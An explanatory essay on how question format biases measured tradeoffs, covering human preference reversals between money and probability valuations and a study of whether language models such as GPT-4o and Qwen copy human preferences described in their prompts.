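Asking for a probability should reverse the difficulty. If people are asked what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble, the safer gamble becomes the hard one to judge. The riskier one is easy because a 19% chance of $23.50 is almost the same as a 19% chance of $24.

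Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people. Well over half of the direct choices favoured the safer gambles. When people valued the gambles in money, they gave the riskier ones higher values on average. When they valued them in probabilities, they gave the safer ones higher values, in line with the choices. Another 152 people did the same with delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. They usually chose the earlier payment but valued the later one more highly in money today. When they answered with a delay instead, they valued the earlier payment more highly.

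Medians showed nearly the same pattern as averages. This is hard to explain by random error alone, because the typical valuation would then agree with the typical choice. The question format seems to have shifted the answers in a consistent direction.

It is less certain that difficulty was the reason. An older explanation, which predicts the same reversal, is that people give more weight to whichever feature is in the same unit as the answer, so they focus on prizes when naming prices and on chances when naming probabilities.

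People's reports of their own uncertainty give some support to the difficulty account. Those who valued gambles in money were 56% more uncertain about the risky gambles than the safe ones, while those who used probabilities were 16% less uncertain about the risky ones. Among people who valued options in money, reversals were about 16 percentage points more common in the more uncertain half, both for gambles and for delayed payments, though the difference was only borderline significant in each experiment.

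These experiments did not involve anybody else's money. If the same pull affects welfare tradeoffs, however, it could drive the two exchange-rate questions apart, just as a habit of naming numbers that are too high would. Suppose someone has a λ of 0.2 and every answer moves a fifth of the way towards the middle of the list:

| Question | True answer | List | Answer given | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
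| What amount for you matches $75 for the friend? | $15 | $0 to $75 | $19.50 | 0.26 |
| What amount for the friend matches $15 for you? | $75 | $0 to $300 | $90 | 0.17 |

The person looks half as generous again in the first format as in the second.

### Copying people's preferences

Imprecise perception is a less obvious explanation for language models, which can usually add two prices correctly. Researchers could test this by giving a model both of Witzig's tasks. If presenting amounts as sums changed how much the model gave but not its answers about which number was larger, difficulty with the amounts would not explain the change in giving. Nobody appears to have run this test.

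In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested a different explanation, that models copy the preferences people seem to have. They told two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B, about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. They also said that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 to 28, 109 to 111 and 407 to 413. In half the sessions, they swapped the currencies' names.

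The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a gamble with equal chances of 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas. Since the currencies are equal in value, the gamble always pays 10. A model that chooses only by value should treat a sure 10 Tenits the same as a sure 10 Tanas.

In 37.5% of the sessions, the model took a sure 10 in the currency people liked but not in the other one. When the sure sum was 5, and taking it cost half the money, the model still did this in 17% of sessions. The human preference therefore did more than break ties, though it had less influence when following it cost more money.

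People may have a good reason to like Tenits, so following their preferences is not necessarily a mistake. In a second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore changed the examples so that people chose the larger amount, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas or 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make the same choices, so these choices are not evidence of a preference for Tenits. The models copied them about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always said in its written answers that people preferred Tenits.

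Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical. But the prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", and gave the choices as examples. A reader could fairly conclude that people did prefer Tenits, even though the numbers do not show it. The test would be much less ambiguous without that statement.

The prompts in their next study described an experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that paid $6 for a win and cost between $2 and $7 for a loss. In one version, most people avoided losses, and in the other, most accepted even a toss with equal gains and losses. When the prompt described the cautious people, Qwen's choices implied that a dollar lost mattered 1.74 times as much as a dollar gained, compared with about 0.93 times when it described the bold ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. It made no significant difference whether the described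 experiment had 10,583 participants or 43, although the smaller sample is much weaker evidence of what people in general prefer.

The models' answers also shifted toward the findings of scientific papers. GPT-4o gave losses a weight of 1.79 after reading the abstract of a review that found strong aversion to losses, and 1.04 after reading an abstract that found almost none. The difference was much smaller for Qwen, at 1.17 and 1.05. However, the prompt told the models to use only the information provided. A model that follows that instruction has little besides the abstract to base its answers on, so this result reflects instruction-following as much as imitation.

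When GPT-4o answered all the coin-toss questions together instead of one at a time, it copied people only where gains and losses were equal, so copying did not lower its average payoff. The question format can therefore change how much a model imitates people, which would change any tradeoff ratio calculated from its answers.

In all these cases, the models copied from information in the prompt. Most studies of models' tradeoffs don't describe human choices in the prompt, so imitation there would have to come from training. Yechiam and Tarabeih make imitation from training more plausible but do not test it. A test would require training similar models on texts that describe different human preferences.

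Results on money games give mixed evidence about whether models imitate published research. Some of the reasons models gave for their dictator offers seemed to come from research on the ultimatum game, as we would expect from imitation. But if the models had simply copied published results, their offers should have fallen as the stakes rose about as much as people's did in India, and no model's did. Even if a model did reproduce the human pattern, that would be weak evidence that it had judged the amounts as people do, because its training data might have described the pattern.

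### What repeating the question removes

Suppose a model's underlying ratio is 0.5, a particular format adds 0.15, and single answers vary around the result with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.03, and the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.003, but both averages will be close to 0.65. Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer in that format without reducing the format's effect.

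Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 100 separate sessions per model in each condition, so a few odd replies did not cause the shift towards the favoured currency. Hung's results fit this, since differences between instruments accounted for more of the variation than differences between repeats.

Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of noise on how often each option is chosen. The person in the earlier example keeps $55 in 60% of choices, while 84% of their stated amounts imply keeping it. Asking a thousand times would make both percentages more precise but would not close the gap between them, because each depends on how noisy the answers are in that format. Similarly, raising a model's temperature can move its choices towards 50% without changing which option it favours.

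Comparing switch points avoids this problem if the noise is symmetric, because the switch point in the example is $50 in both formats. Exchange rates derived from fitted utilities are also partly protected. If extra noise halves every gap in utility, it halves both the gap between two groups and the effect of saving more people, so their ratio stays the same.

In people, random error and systematic bias are harder to separate, because random error can cause bias. Under the model of imprecise perception, a person's impression of the amounts varies from trial to trial, but their expectation shifts their judgement in the same direction each time. Witzig's students saw every pair of amounts five times. Averaging those five answers would not remove this bias, but making the amounts easier to judge would.

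For language models, the equivalent step is to change the format or remove the reports of human behaviour, and see whether the ratio moves. Averaging over several formats can also help, but only to the extent that they push the ratio in different directions. If every format pushes the ratio up, the average will be too high.
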